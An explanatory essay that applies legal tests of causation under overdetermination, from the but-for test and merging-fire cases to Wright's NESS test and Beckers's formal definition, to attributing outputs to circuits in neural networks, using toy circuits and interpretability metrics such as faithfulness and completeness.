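# Legal tests for causation under overdetermination as tools for circuit attribution

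## Causes, circuits and two kinds of redundancy

Circuit attribution is the branch of AI interpretability concerned with identifying which internal parts of a neural network produced a given output. Researchers mostly do this by switching a part off, or giving it the value it had on some other input, and checking whether the output changes. This method fails when two parts do the same job. When researchers switch one off, the other still produces the same output, so a part that was working looks as if it did nothing.

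Courts face an older version of this problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have burned down alone. Neither fire was necessary for the loss, but the court still has to decide who caused it. Legal theorists proposed the NESS test for such cases. It defines a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. How much such a test can help with neural networks depends on how closely the two problems match.

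### The forward pass as a causal graph

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of arithmetic called the forward pass. Most language models today are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer holds attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any layer as the numbers that encode the input plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. A unit's activation is its output on a given input. A component is any unit a researcher can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or an edge that carries one unit's output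 to another.

Structural equations can express all this. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of the variables that directly determine it. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes three for a small network: H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1) and Y = f3(H2), where X is the input, H1 and H2 are hidden activations and Y is the output. Drawing an arrow from each variable to the ones that directly depend on it produces a causal graph. X comes from outside the system, and once it has a value, the equations determine all the other variables.

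An intervention replaces one equation with a constant. If H1 is set to zero, H2 and Y follow from that zero, whatever X was. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, sums up the correspondence in the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph". An epidemiologist has to infer the arrows from data and can rarely change a variable at will, whereas an interpretability researcher knows every arrow from the start and can set any node while reading all the others. However, there are a great many nodes, and they have no obvious meaning.

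The graph also does not show which nodes were causes. *What caused what?* (2017) points out that, in both artificial networks and brain circuits, knowing every element, its state, its connections and its dynamics does not automatically reveal what caused what. Structural equations give the result of any intervention, but, as *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) notes, they do not specify what counts as a cause in a particular instance. That requires a definition of causation, which legal theorists have long debated.

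### Circuits, and how researchers grade them

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is hypothesised to produce a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, finishes a sentence that names two people and then breaks off. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, the text stops after "John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The paper measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56. The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads.

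Experiments of this kind compare a clean input, which is a prompt that shows the behaviour, with a corrupted input, which is a changed prompt that does not. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a good corrupted input as one that keeps the overall structure of the prompt and alters only the signal that matters for the task. Wang and colleagues swapped in three unrelated names, so the sentence was still grammatical but no longer indicated an answer.

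Ablating a component means replacing its activation with zero, a mean, or its value on another input. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a baseline. They instead used the mean over sentences with three unrelated names. For a head that passes on a name, this mean preserves the information that some name is coming but removes the information about which one.

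Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts the measure on a common scale:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

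A perfect circuit scores 1, but so can a circuit that leaves out half of what the model was using, if the half it includes can do the task alone. Completeness is meant to detect such omissions, and it has two definitions. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if its score stays close to the full model's when any subset of the circuit is knocked out of both. The 2026 paper instead removes the whole circuit and applies the formula above to the rest of the model, to check whether it can still do the task. Confusingly, a perfect circuit then has a completeness of 0.

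Omissions matter because removing a discovered mechanism may leave a duplicate working. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads they had found that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

According to Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to account for. They list redundant pathways among the reasons circuits are rarely strictly necessary and sufficient.

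### Causes in general and the cause of this output

"Smoking causes cancer" is a claim about general causality, while "smoking caused Bill's cancer" is a claim about actual causality. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, borrows these examples from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern to explain the distinction. Philosophers also call the two kinds type and token causation. According to *From Type to Token* (2026), evidence for a type claim comes from regularities across a population. A token claim concerns one event, and its truth depends on what would have happened to that event had things gone differently.

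Circuit research contains both. Barez and colleagues distinguish task-level circuits, which researchers find by averaging over a dataset of prompts, from query-level circuits, which describe the computation on a single prompt. The 26-head circuit is task-level. Averages can mislead someone looking for the cause of one output, because a component that produces the full effect on half the prompts and no effect on the rest has the same mean effect as one that produces half the effect on every prompt.

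A court asks whether a particular fire burned a particular house, not whether fires burn houses in general. The legal tests are therefore tests of token causation, and their nearest counterpart in circuit analysis is attribution on a single prompt.

### The but-for test and the two fires

The ordinary legal test for causation is the but-for test, under which C caused E only if E would not have happened without C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls it by far the dominant explicit test for cause in fact in both tort and criminal law. Cause in fact is the part of the causal inquiry that lawyers treat as a matter of fact rather than policy. The test is appealing because people who want to explain a harm, or to blame someone for it, usually care whether the act made a difference.

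In structural equations, the but-for test becomes an intervention. Dyrkolbotn counts X as a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred and X has some other possible value that would have prevented it. The verdict therefore depends on which values count as possible. Suppose one dose of poison kills, Jane gives Bob half a dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, she is a but-for cause, because Jane's half would not have killed him. If Julie's only alternative was to give half, nobody is a but-for cause, because two halves still make a lethal dose. Ablation involves the same kind of choice, between a zero, a mean and a corrupted value, and that choice can also change the verdict.

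Either of the two fires would have burned the house down without the other, so neither passes the but-for test, and the test counts neither as a cause. Only the pair passes, because the house would have survived if both fires had been absent.

A finer description of the effect can show that it depended on both causes. If the house would have burned more slowly with only one fire, its faster burning depended on both. This approach could also help with neural networks, whose outputs come in degrees, but Mueller (2024) considers it in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* and is not satisfied. Researchers usually pick a threshold below which an effect does not count, which turns a graded measurement back into a yes or no. The finer description helps when effects add up, which Mueller thinks is the more common case in networks. It does little when they saturate, because if two neurons each push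 a third close to its ceiling, ablating either one barely changes the third.

In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) treat the but-for test as a corollary of a broader test based on sufficiency. In their view, the but-for test works only when the effect is not overdetermined, meaning that it had no more causes, actual or backup, than were needed to produce it.

### Duplicative causation and preemption

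In an old philosophers' example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. In one version, the rocks arrive together and shatter it. In the version that *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) retells, Suzy's rock gets there first. The bottle would still break without Suzy's throw in either version, so the but-for test gives the same result for both. Most people would say that Billy helped break the bottle if the rocks landed together, but that he missed if Suzy's landed first.

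Rocks that land together are a case of duplicative causation, in which all the redundant causes operate, as when the fires merge. Suzy's early rock is a case of preemption, in which one cause operates and keeps an otherwise sufficient cause from operating. Mueller and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) use "overdetermination" only for the duplicative kind. Richard Wright's 1985 article on causation in tort law applies the word to both kinds, according to the anonymous reading notes in Wikisum's *Wright*. The broader usage is handier because the but-for test fails for both.

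The two kinds of redundancy differ in what happens between the causes and the effect. Observing this with a bottle takes a witness or a slow-motion camera, but in a network the researcher can read off the activations in between.

### Three toy circuits

Three small circuits are enough to show the patterns. Each component is either on (1) or off (0), and ablating one means turning it off. All inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

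| Circuit | Equations | Clean run | Any one component off | Y goes to 0 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Y = min(1, A1 + A2) | A1 = A2 = 1, Y = 1 | Y = 1 | A1 and A2 are both off |
| TWO-OF-THREE | Y = 1 if at least two of A1, A2, A3 are on | A1 = A2 = A3 = 1, Y = 1 | Y = 1 | any two are off |
| BACKUP | K = S and not P; Y = P or K | P = S = 1, K = 0, Y = 1 | Y = 1 | P is off, and S or K is off too |

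An OR gate has the same structure as the two-fires case. Because Y is capped at 1, turning off one input doesn't change it. Without the cap, Y would be 2 in the clean run, and turning off either input would lower it by exactly 1. It is less clear how often real models contain such a cap. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in both biological and artificial networks, whereas Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because much redundancy is only partial.

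In TWO-OF-THREE, unlike OR, no single input is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its legal counterpart as a "mixed" case, in which there are three or more factors and any two are enough for the harm.

In BACKUP, P normally sets Y to 1. K is a backup, fed by the signal S, that turns on only when P is off, so Y stays at 1 even when P is turned off. *The Hydra Effect* uses nearly the same model for what it calls self-repair. The output is x plus a correction, which is zero when x has its normal value and compensates for the loss when someone sets x to zero.

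For all four combinations of P and S, BACKUP computes "P or S", the same function that OR computes from A1 and A2. Varying the inputs and observing only the output therefore cannot distinguish the two circuits. But in the clean run, both inputs to OR contribute to the output, which is duplicative causation, while in BACKUP the route through K is inactive and P has preempted it, as the value of K shows.

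Mueller suggests that preemption is the easier kind of redundancy to uncover, since ablation would reveal the active component, and ablating that component would then reveal its backup. This holds if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. Here the backup, K, makes up for all of it, so ablating the active component, P, has no visible effect and reveals neither component.

The two definitions of completeness agree on the toy circuit OR but disagree on TWO-OF-THREE. If a researcher studying OR reports A1 as the whole circuit, the reported circuit is perfectly faithful, but both definitions reveal the omission because A2 keeps Y at 1 after A1 is removed. If the researcher studies TWO-OF-THREE and reports A1 and A2, faithfulness is again 1. Removing both leaves only A3, which cannot turn Y on by itself, so the removal test gives 0, the perfect score, even though the reported circuit is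 missing A3. The definition that Wang and colleagues use detects the error, because knocking out A1 alone turns Y off in the reported circuit but not in the full one, where A2 and A3 are still on. However, their definition requires searching every subset of the circuit, and their 26 heads already had too many subsets to check, so they had to sample.

The choice of A1 and A2 was arbitrary, because A1 and A3 or A2 and A3 would have been just as faithful. Trained networks can show the same ambiguity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work on networks small enough for researchers to enumerate every candidate explanation. In those networks, several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour.

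## How courts decide cause when there was more than one sufficient cause

Courts in common-law countries start from the but-for test and depart from it only when redundant causes would make its result absurd. They have developed these exceptions case by case for more than a century, and their reasons mix claims about what happened with claims about who ought to pay. Only the claims about what happened can apply to a neural network, because there is nobody to blame or compensate.

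### The but-for test as the default

American courts often take their wording of the test from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law on civil wrongs published by the American Law Institute. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so courts can adopt its rules but need not. The third version of the *Restatement of the Law Torts* adopts the but-for test, in section 26, as its standard for factual cause. According to a comment, a harm has many such causes, and the defendant's conduct need only be one of them. The Institute deals separately with "scope of liability", or how far responsibility should extend, which most lawyers call proximate cause.

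*Doull v. Foster*, a 2021 decision of the highest court in Massachusetts, illustrates the test. Laura Doull went to a nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, three times with shortness of breath, which Foster attributed to asthma and allergies. Doull had blood clots in her lungs and later died of the complications. The jury found that Foster had been negligent in missing the clots but that her negligence had not caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that the clots were already chronic and that a diagnosis that spring would have changed nothing. To reach this verdict, the jurors had to imagine a careful examination in place of the careless one, with everything else unchanged, rather than the clinic without Foster. This is closer to giving a component its value on another input than to setting it to zero.

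Doull's family argued that the jury should have applied a looser test because there were several possible causes. The court disagreed because several causes can each be necessary for the same harm, in which case each passes the but-for test.

The US Supreme Court had taken a similarly strict view of a criminal statute in *Burrage v. United States* (Scalia, 2014). Joshua Banka died after a binge on heroin, oxycodone and other drugs. Marcus Burrage had sold him the heroin, and federal law sets a 20-year minimum sentence when death "results from" a drug the defendant supplied. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing was not enough. Scalia, writing for the Court, reasoned that a baseball team's 1–0 victory results from a home run by its first batter, but nobody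 would say the same if the team won 5–2.

The government had instead proposed a group rule, under which a drug would count as a cause if it contributed to a combined force that was a but-for cause of death. Scalia found a nearly identical rule in a leading treatise, *Prosser and Keeton on Torts*, which says that when several people's conduct together is a but-for cause, but applying the but-for test to each person separately would clear them all, each person's conduct is a cause. He rejected the government's rule partly because Congress had not written it into the statute and courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. That reason doesn't apply to networks, but his other reason does. The government conceded that some contributions were too small to count, but it could not specify how large one had to be.

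No expert in Burrage's case said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka, so the case was unlike one of merging fires. Scalia therefore left open what courts should do when two causes are each sufficient.

### Merging fires

The American rule for merging fires goes back to *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1920. In October 1918, fire destroyed Anderson's property. He blamed a bog fire, which he said one of the railway's locomotives had started. The railway showed that other fires had been burning to the west and northwest. The trial judge told the jurors that if some greater fire had swept over the bog fire, they had to decide whether the bog fire was still a "material or substantial factor" in the damage.

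On appeal, the railway relied on *Cook*, an 1898 Wisconsin decision. In that case, a railway escaped liability because its fire had joined another for which no responsible party was known, and the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway. The Minnesota judges refused to adopt that rule. They doubted that the evidence raised the point but assumed that it did, and that assumption made their decision famous. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022), generations of lawyers have cited the decision for the proposition that a wrongdoer can be liable for harm that another sufficient cause would have produced anyway.

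Wisconsin's supreme court returned to the problem seven years later in *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co.* (Owen, 1927). A fire from the northeast and a fire from the northwest met 940 feet from Kingston's property and then burned it down. Sparks from a locomotive had started the northeast fire, but nobody knew who had started the northwest one. Either fire alone would have destroyed the property, and the court made the railway pay for all the damage.

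Owen reasoned that nobody could divide the damage between the fires, and that if each of two wrongdoers could escape liability by blaming the other's fire, the victim would bear the loss. But he said the railway might have escaped liability if it had proved that the northwest fire had a natural origin, such as lightning. He also allowed that a small fire might stop being a cause if a raging forest fire completely engulfed it.

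The exception for lightning cannot be about physical causation, because the flames that crossed the last 940 feet would have been the same whether a person or lightning had started one of the fires. The exception reflects the view that it is fair for a wrongdoer to escape liability by pointing to bad luck, but not by pointing to another wrongdoer. Sebok (2024) argues that the third Restatement firmly sides with *Anderson*. Under it, Sebok explains in *Damages*, a second sufficient cause does not stop a wrongdoer's act from being a cause in fact. A separate section, in the volume on remedies, covers how much the wrongdoer pays, with one rule for two wrongful causes and another for a wrongful cause that coincides with an innocent one. Because the third Restatement settles what caused the harm before it addresses payment, it is easier to apply to networks than Owen's opinion.

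### The trouble with "substantial factor"

The first two Restatements turned the phrase "substantial factor" into a general test. According to *Doull v. Foster*, they required a defendant's negligence to be a substantial factor in every case and, in most cases, also a but-for cause. They dropped the but-for requirement when two forces were "actively operating" at once and each was sufficient by itself to cause the harm. Courts later used the same phrase in asbestos and other toxic exposure cases, where the victim usually cannot show which exposures were needed to produce the disease. The Petrie-Flom Center credits Sebok with documenting how the two uses became confused.

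Critics object that "substantial factor" states a conclusion without giving jurors a way to reach it. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, agrees with the torts scholar Dan Dobbs that it is "not so much a test as an incantation". Jurors have nothing to remove, measure or compare, so whether they call a fire substantial depends on whether they already believe it burned the house. The Massachusetts court added that the test may lead jurors to excuse a small act that was necessary for the harm, or to punish serious negligence that made no difference to it.

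The toy circuit OR has the same difficulty. In the clean run, A1 has its maximum activation of 1, but turning it off changes the output by 0. A1 is "substantial" if judged by its activation but not if judged by its ablation effect, and the word doesn't specify which to use. A threshold on ablation effects at least specifies what to measure, though in OR it would exclude both inputs.

A concurring judge in *Doull v. Foster* defended the old "substantial factor" test. The judge argued that the but-for test makes jurors speculate about worlds that never existed, whereas "substantial factor" directs them to what actually happened and to the defendant's part in it. This is an advantage when one cause preempts another, since the two candidates then differ in what they actually did. But the test doesn't tell jurors what to look for in those events. The majority dropped the phrase for ordinary negligence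 and for merging fires, and kept it for toxic exposure only because no such case was before the court.

### Section 27 and causal sets

The third Restatement replaces the phrase with a rule for redundant causes. Section 27, which Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reproduces, treats each of several acts as a factual cause if each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time. In effect, a court removes the other acts and applies the but-for test to the one that remains. In OR, A1 is necessary for the output when A2 is off, and A2 is necessary when A1 is off, so both are causes.

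The Massachusetts court wrote a jury instruction on this basis. The judge tells jurors a story about two campers whose unattended fires join and destroy a hunting lodge. The judge then explains that factual causation is satisfied when each competing cause was sufficient on its own to produce the harm and each was "in operation" when the harm occurred. The court expected judges to need the instruction very rarely.

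The word "alone" leaves a gap in section 27. If three people lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and any two of them could have pushed it over, no one person's push would have been enough alone. The Institute uses this example, which has the same structure as the toy circuit TWO-OF-THREE, in a comment to section 27. It concludes that all three people caused the car's destruction, because each push was necessary to at least one "causal set", a group of conditions that together were enough for the harm. Push A is necessary to the set of A and B, even though B and C would have been enough without it. This reasoning is very close to Richard Wright's NESS test.

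Judges and lawyers disagree about whether this is an improvement. Weigand objects that causal sets let a court find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient for the harm, and the comment does allow this. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), in a sentence that *Doull v. Foster* quotes, that conduct which is neither necessary nor sufficient cannot strictly have caused the outcome. By that reasoning, none of the three people at the roadside caused the car to fall, which is hard to accept. The Massachusetts judges treated causal sets as a teaching aid that leaves the but-for test unchanged. That is true when there is only one set, because every member is then necessary, but not when sets overlap, which is the situation the comment was written to address.

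### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

The UK Supreme Court decided the same point on a much larger scale after the Covid-19 lockdowns. Many businesses were insured against interruption following a case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the local cases had not caused the losses, because the government would have closed the country even if there had been no cases within 25 miles of any given business. Hamblen and Leggatt (2021), in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*, agreed that the government would probably have acted in the same way, but still found for the policyholders on causation.

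About 20 circles of that size cover England. If a court applied the but-for test to each circle in turn, it would find each time that the cases inside did not cause the lockdown, and the lockdown would seem to have had no cause. Hamblen and Leggatt illustrated this with a hypothetical adapted from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, but they thought it absurd to conclude that no one had caused the bus to fall. They reached the same conclusion about a company board that votes unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. In their view, all the Covid cases in the country were equal causes of the national measures.

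As a fallback, the insurers argued that the court should weigh all the cases inside the circle against all those outside it, and treat the much larger outside group as the real cause. *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court's summary of the ruling, records that the judges rejected this weighing as unworkable and unreasonable. They held that a single case inside the circle by the date of the measure was enough to establish causation.

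Interpretability researchers cannot simply borrow this reasoning, because they would first have to establish which components combined to produce the output. The appeal judges already knew which events had combined, because the trial court had found that ministers were responding to information about all the cases in the country. The judges therefore did not have to say how to tell a person who pushes the bus from a person who rests a hand on it, but drawing that distinction among a network's components is most of the researchers' work.

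In the judgment, Hamblen and Leggatt also disagreed with Wright about very small contributions. Wright had argued that someone who adds a teaspoon of water to a flood contributes to it as a matter of fact, and that people deny this only because they do not think that person should be liable. If a million people each added a teaspoon and no teaspoon counted, he argued, the flood would have no cause. Hamblen and Leggatt did not think causation was purely a question of fact. Whether one of very many events counts as a cause, they wrote, depends on the context in which someone asks, and in an insurance case that context is what the insurer agreed to cover.

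### Preempted causes and successive injuries

In all the cases so far, the redundant causes operated together. In a standard law school example, a poisoner puts a slow, lethal dose in someone's tea, and a gunman shoots the victim dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoner attempted murder but did not kill anyone, because the poison had not yet done any of the damage by which it would have killed.

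The gunman cannot use the poison as a defence, because without the shot the victim would have lived for some hours longer. The shot is therefore a but-for cause of the death at the time it happened. Under Section 27, the poisoner is not a cause because the poison would not have killed "at the same time". The second Restatement reached the same result by requiring forces that were actively operating, and the Massachusetts instruction does so by requiring causes in operation when the harm occurs.

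Successive injuries are harder, because the earlier cause has already done its damage when the later one occurs. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a negligent driver injured a man's leg. Before the trial, a robber shot the man in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that his liability ended with the shooting, since the injured leg no longer existed. The House of Lords held that the driver remained liable for the disability he had caused. The robber would have been liable only for making an already damaged leg worse, so ending the driver's liability would have left the victim without full compensation.

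The Lords reached the opposite result in *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981). A fall at work had halved a man's earning capacity, and a few years later an unrelated spinal disease left him unable to work. The Lords held that the employer's liability for lost earnings ended when the disease disabled him. Damages for future earnings always allow for the chance that illness would have cut a career short, and in this case the illness had actually occurred. The Lords criticised the reasoning in *Baker* but did not overrule the decision.

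The two cases look much the same causally. In each, an injury caused a disability, and a later event would have caused at least as much disability even without the injury. The results differ because the robber was a wrongdoer who owed only part of the loss, while the disease was one of the ordinary misfortunes that damages already take into account. Neither consideration has a counterpart in a forward pass. But the cases do show that a cause can account for an effect during one period but not the next. This matters for a model that writes a long answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because the component that caused the first token may not have caused the tenth.

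### When nobody knows which cause operated

Two other cases are often discussed alongside the merging fires, although their difficulty is a lack of evidence. In the first, *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third man, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye, but no one could show which gun. *The Controversial Comment C* (Sanders, 2009) calls this the "indeterminate defendant" situation. Under the rule now in section 28(b) of the Restatement, the burden of proof shifts to the defendants if the victim sues everyone who exposed him to the risk and shows that at least one of them caused the harm, but cannot reasonably prove which.

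In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors could not identify whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk.

A small change in the facts turns these cases into cases of redundancy. Hamblen and Leggatt describe two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment, and medical evidence shows that either bullet would have killed him instantly. The court knows everything that happened, and the but-for test still clears both hunters. In *Summers*, the court could have applied the but-for test if it had known which gun fired the pellet.

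An interpretability researcher can read and change every activation, so they seldom lack evidence the way the *Summers* court did. When the evidence is insufficient, a burden of proof only determines who loses, so the researcher should run more tests or report that the question is open.

### Applying the legal tests to the toy circuits

Much of the doctrine is not useful for circuits because it concerns how people should treat one another. This includes the human origin of the second fire, the worry that both wrongdoers will escape, the burden of proof, the rule of lenity for criminal statutes and the treatment of later illness. The rest is a few claims about sufficiency, necessity and operation that can be checked on a circuit. The table applies them to the clean runs of the three toy circuits, where a component "acts" if it is on.

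| Test | OR | TWO-OF-THREE | BACKUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one component at a time | none | none | none |
| Group rule from the Prosser treatise | A1, A2 | A1, A2, A3 | P, S |
| Section 27 as worded | A1, A2 | none | P, S |
| Section 27 with causal sets | A1, A2 | A1, A2, A3 | P, S |
| Massachusetts instruction | A1, A2 | none | none |

The group rule works well on the first two circuits, but it needs a restriction that the treatise doesn't state: every member must be necessary for the group to be a but-for cause. Without this restriction, if OR had a third component, Z, connected to nothing, Z would count as a cause. The group of A1, A2 and Z is a but-for cause of the output, and no member is a but-for cause on its own.

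Every test in the table gives the wrong answer for BACKUP. The right answer is P alone, since the backup route from S through K stayed inactive. Under section 27, S counts as well, because it would have turned the output on through K if P had been off. The words "at the same time" exclude the poisoner, because poison takes longer than a bullet, but they do not exclude S, because the backup would deliver the same output as P at the same point in the forward pass.

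The Massachusetts instruction fails in the opposite way. It excludes S if "in operation" refers to the whole route from S to the output rather than to S alone, which is on. But the instruction applies only when at least two sufficient causes are operating, and here there is one. The but-for test therefore applies to P, and P fails it because the backup would have replaced it. A gunman in P's position is convicted because his victim died sooner than the poison would have killed him, but P makes no such difference to the timing of the output.

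Courts have rarely faced this problem, because two physical processes almost never produce the same harm at exactly the same moment by different routes. In a network with a perfect backup, this happens on every run. To identify P, a test has to trace each route from candidate to output and check that every step took place. The clean run already provides the values needed for that check.

The dispute over the teaspoon is harder to settle by inspecting the model. A transformer's output depends on a sum of very many terms, many of them tiny relative to the total, like a teaspoon of water added to a flood. On Wright's view, every term contributed, and leaving some out of a circuit is a choice about what to report. On Hamblen and Leggatt's view, whether a tiny term is a cause at all depends on the purpose of the question. They would disagree about the word "cause", but neither view gives a researcher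 a cut-off for which terms to include. Removing a behaviour from a model may require finding nearly all of the small contributors, while explaining it to a reader will require far fewer.

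## The NESS test stated exactly

Every legal test in the table failed on BACKUP because none of them requires that each step from a candidate cause to the output took place. The NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, can include this requirement, but its result on BACKUP depends on what "sufficient" means. Richard Wright, who named the test, defined the term in detail in 2011, and the philosopher Sander Beckers stated that definition mathematically in 2020.

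### From Mill to Wright

John Stuart Mill supplied the main idea in 1843. He argued that an effect usually follows from a set of conditions, rarely from a single one, and that people pick out one member of the set as "the cause" for their own purposes. According to Wright and Puppe, Mill also assumed that only one such set would be complete in any given situation. That assumption excludes cases of merging fires, where each fire completes its own set.

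The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré dropped the assumption in their 1959 treatise *Causation in the Law*. They wrote that a condition may be necessary merely as "one of a set of conditions jointly sufficient" for the consequence, because the set would be incomplete without it. Each of two merging fires is necessary in this sense. But the definition was only a preliminary step for Hart and Honoré, who mainly wanted to explain why people call one or two factors causes and treat the rest as background, and lawyers paid it little attention.

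The philosopher John Mackie published a similar idea in 1965 called INUS, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit is insufficient alone because it also needs something flammable nearby, but it is a necessary part of that combination. The combination is sufficient for a fire but unnecessary, because lightning could also have started one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021) treats INUS and NESS as two formulations of the same intuition. However, Wright and Puppe point out that Mackie used INUS only to describe general laws and kept the but-for test for single events. When two events were each sufficient for an outcome, he counted the pair as a cause but denied that either event was one.

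In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) named the NESS test and applied it to single events. Ingeborg Puppe, a German legal scholar, had independently developed much the same test in 1980. Wright counted every necessary element of a sufficient set as a cause, rather than only the few that Hart and Honoré wanted to single out. He and Puppe both extended the test to causes too weak to produce the effect alone, such as each of the three pushes on the car at the edge of the mountain road.

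Wright and Puppe disagree about unequal contributions. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses an example of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause the injury. The first discharge is a but-for cause. The second seems not to be a cause, since the first was enough alone. On Wright's approach, a court can truthfully describe the first discharge as "at least 1 unit", and the second defendant's 13 units then complete a sufficient set. Puppe rejects this approach and does not count a contribution that was too small alone when another was large enough alone.

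In 1988, Wright distinguished three strengths of necessity. A condition is strictly necessary if the effect never occurs without it. It is strongly necessary if it passes the but-for test. It is weakly necessary if some sufficient set of actual conditions would stop being sufficient without it. The NESS test requires only weak necessity. Wright later expanded the acronym more clearly as "necessary for the sufficiency of a sufficient set" in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*.

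Wright (2011), in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation*, then separated two kinds of sufficiency. A set is lawfully sufficient if the effect follows from it by any chain of reasoning from the laws of nature. Causal sufficiency also requires that every condition in the "if" part of a causal law actually holds, and that the law runs from cause to effect. In the example of the poisoner and the gunman, the poison is lawfully sufficient because it guarantees death. But the law by which poison kills requires the victim to be alive when the poison takes effect. The shot kills the victim first, so the set containing the poison is never causally sufficient.

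### Beckers's definition

In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) expresses Wright's account in structural equations. He reads the equation for E as a set of causal laws. For example, the equation E = A or B contains the laws "if A, then E" and "if B, then E".

He first defines sufficiency. A set of variables, each with a particular value, is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E yields e whatever values the other variables take. This includes combinations of values that would never arise without an intervention. In BACKUP, for instance, P and K are never on together in an ordinary run, but a researcher could set them that way. Background conditions outside the model, such as the oxygen in a model of a fire, stay fixed.

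On this basis, C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there is a set W of other variables, with values w, that meets three conditions:

- C = c and W = w both hold in the actual run.
- C = c and W = w are together sufficient for E = e.
- W = w is not sufficient for E = e without C = c.

Beckers calls W = w a witness. It can be empty, in which case C = c is sufficient alone.

Finally, C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from C = c to E = e. For example, C may directly cause D, and D may directly cause E.

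In OR, A1 alone is sufficient because Y is 1 whether A2 is on or off. The empty set is not sufficient because Y is 0 when both inputs are off. A1 is therefore a direct NESS cause with an empty witness, and so is A2. A2 can't be a witness for A1 because A2 is already sufficient without A1, but the test requires only one working witness.

In TWO-OF-THREE, A1 is not sufficient alone, because A2 and A3 could both be off. A1 and A2 together keep Y at 1 whatever the value of A3, but A2 alone does not. A1 is therefore a cause, with either A2 or A3 as its witness. The same reasoning applies to A2 and A3, so all three inputs are causes, each as part of a sufficient pair.

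In BACKUP, P is a cause for the same reason as A1 in OR. Y is 1 whenever P is on, and it can be 0 otherwise. K = 1 is not a cause, because K was off in the clean run. K = 0 occurred, but it never helps to turn Y on, so no sufficient set needs it. S = 1 is not a cause either, because S could affect Y only through K. S = 1 did not cause K = 0, since P kept K off, and K = 0 did not cause Y = 1. P is therefore the only cause of the output, which is the right answer.

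This result depends on including K in the model. If a researcher leaves K out and writes Y = P or S, the model becomes an OR gate and S counts as a cause, although the circuit has not changed. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, likewise concludes that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which candidate actually produced the effect.

### Weak necessity without but-for necessity

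Beckers illustrates the difference between weak necessity and but-for necessity with this equation:

E = (C and B) or (not C and A)

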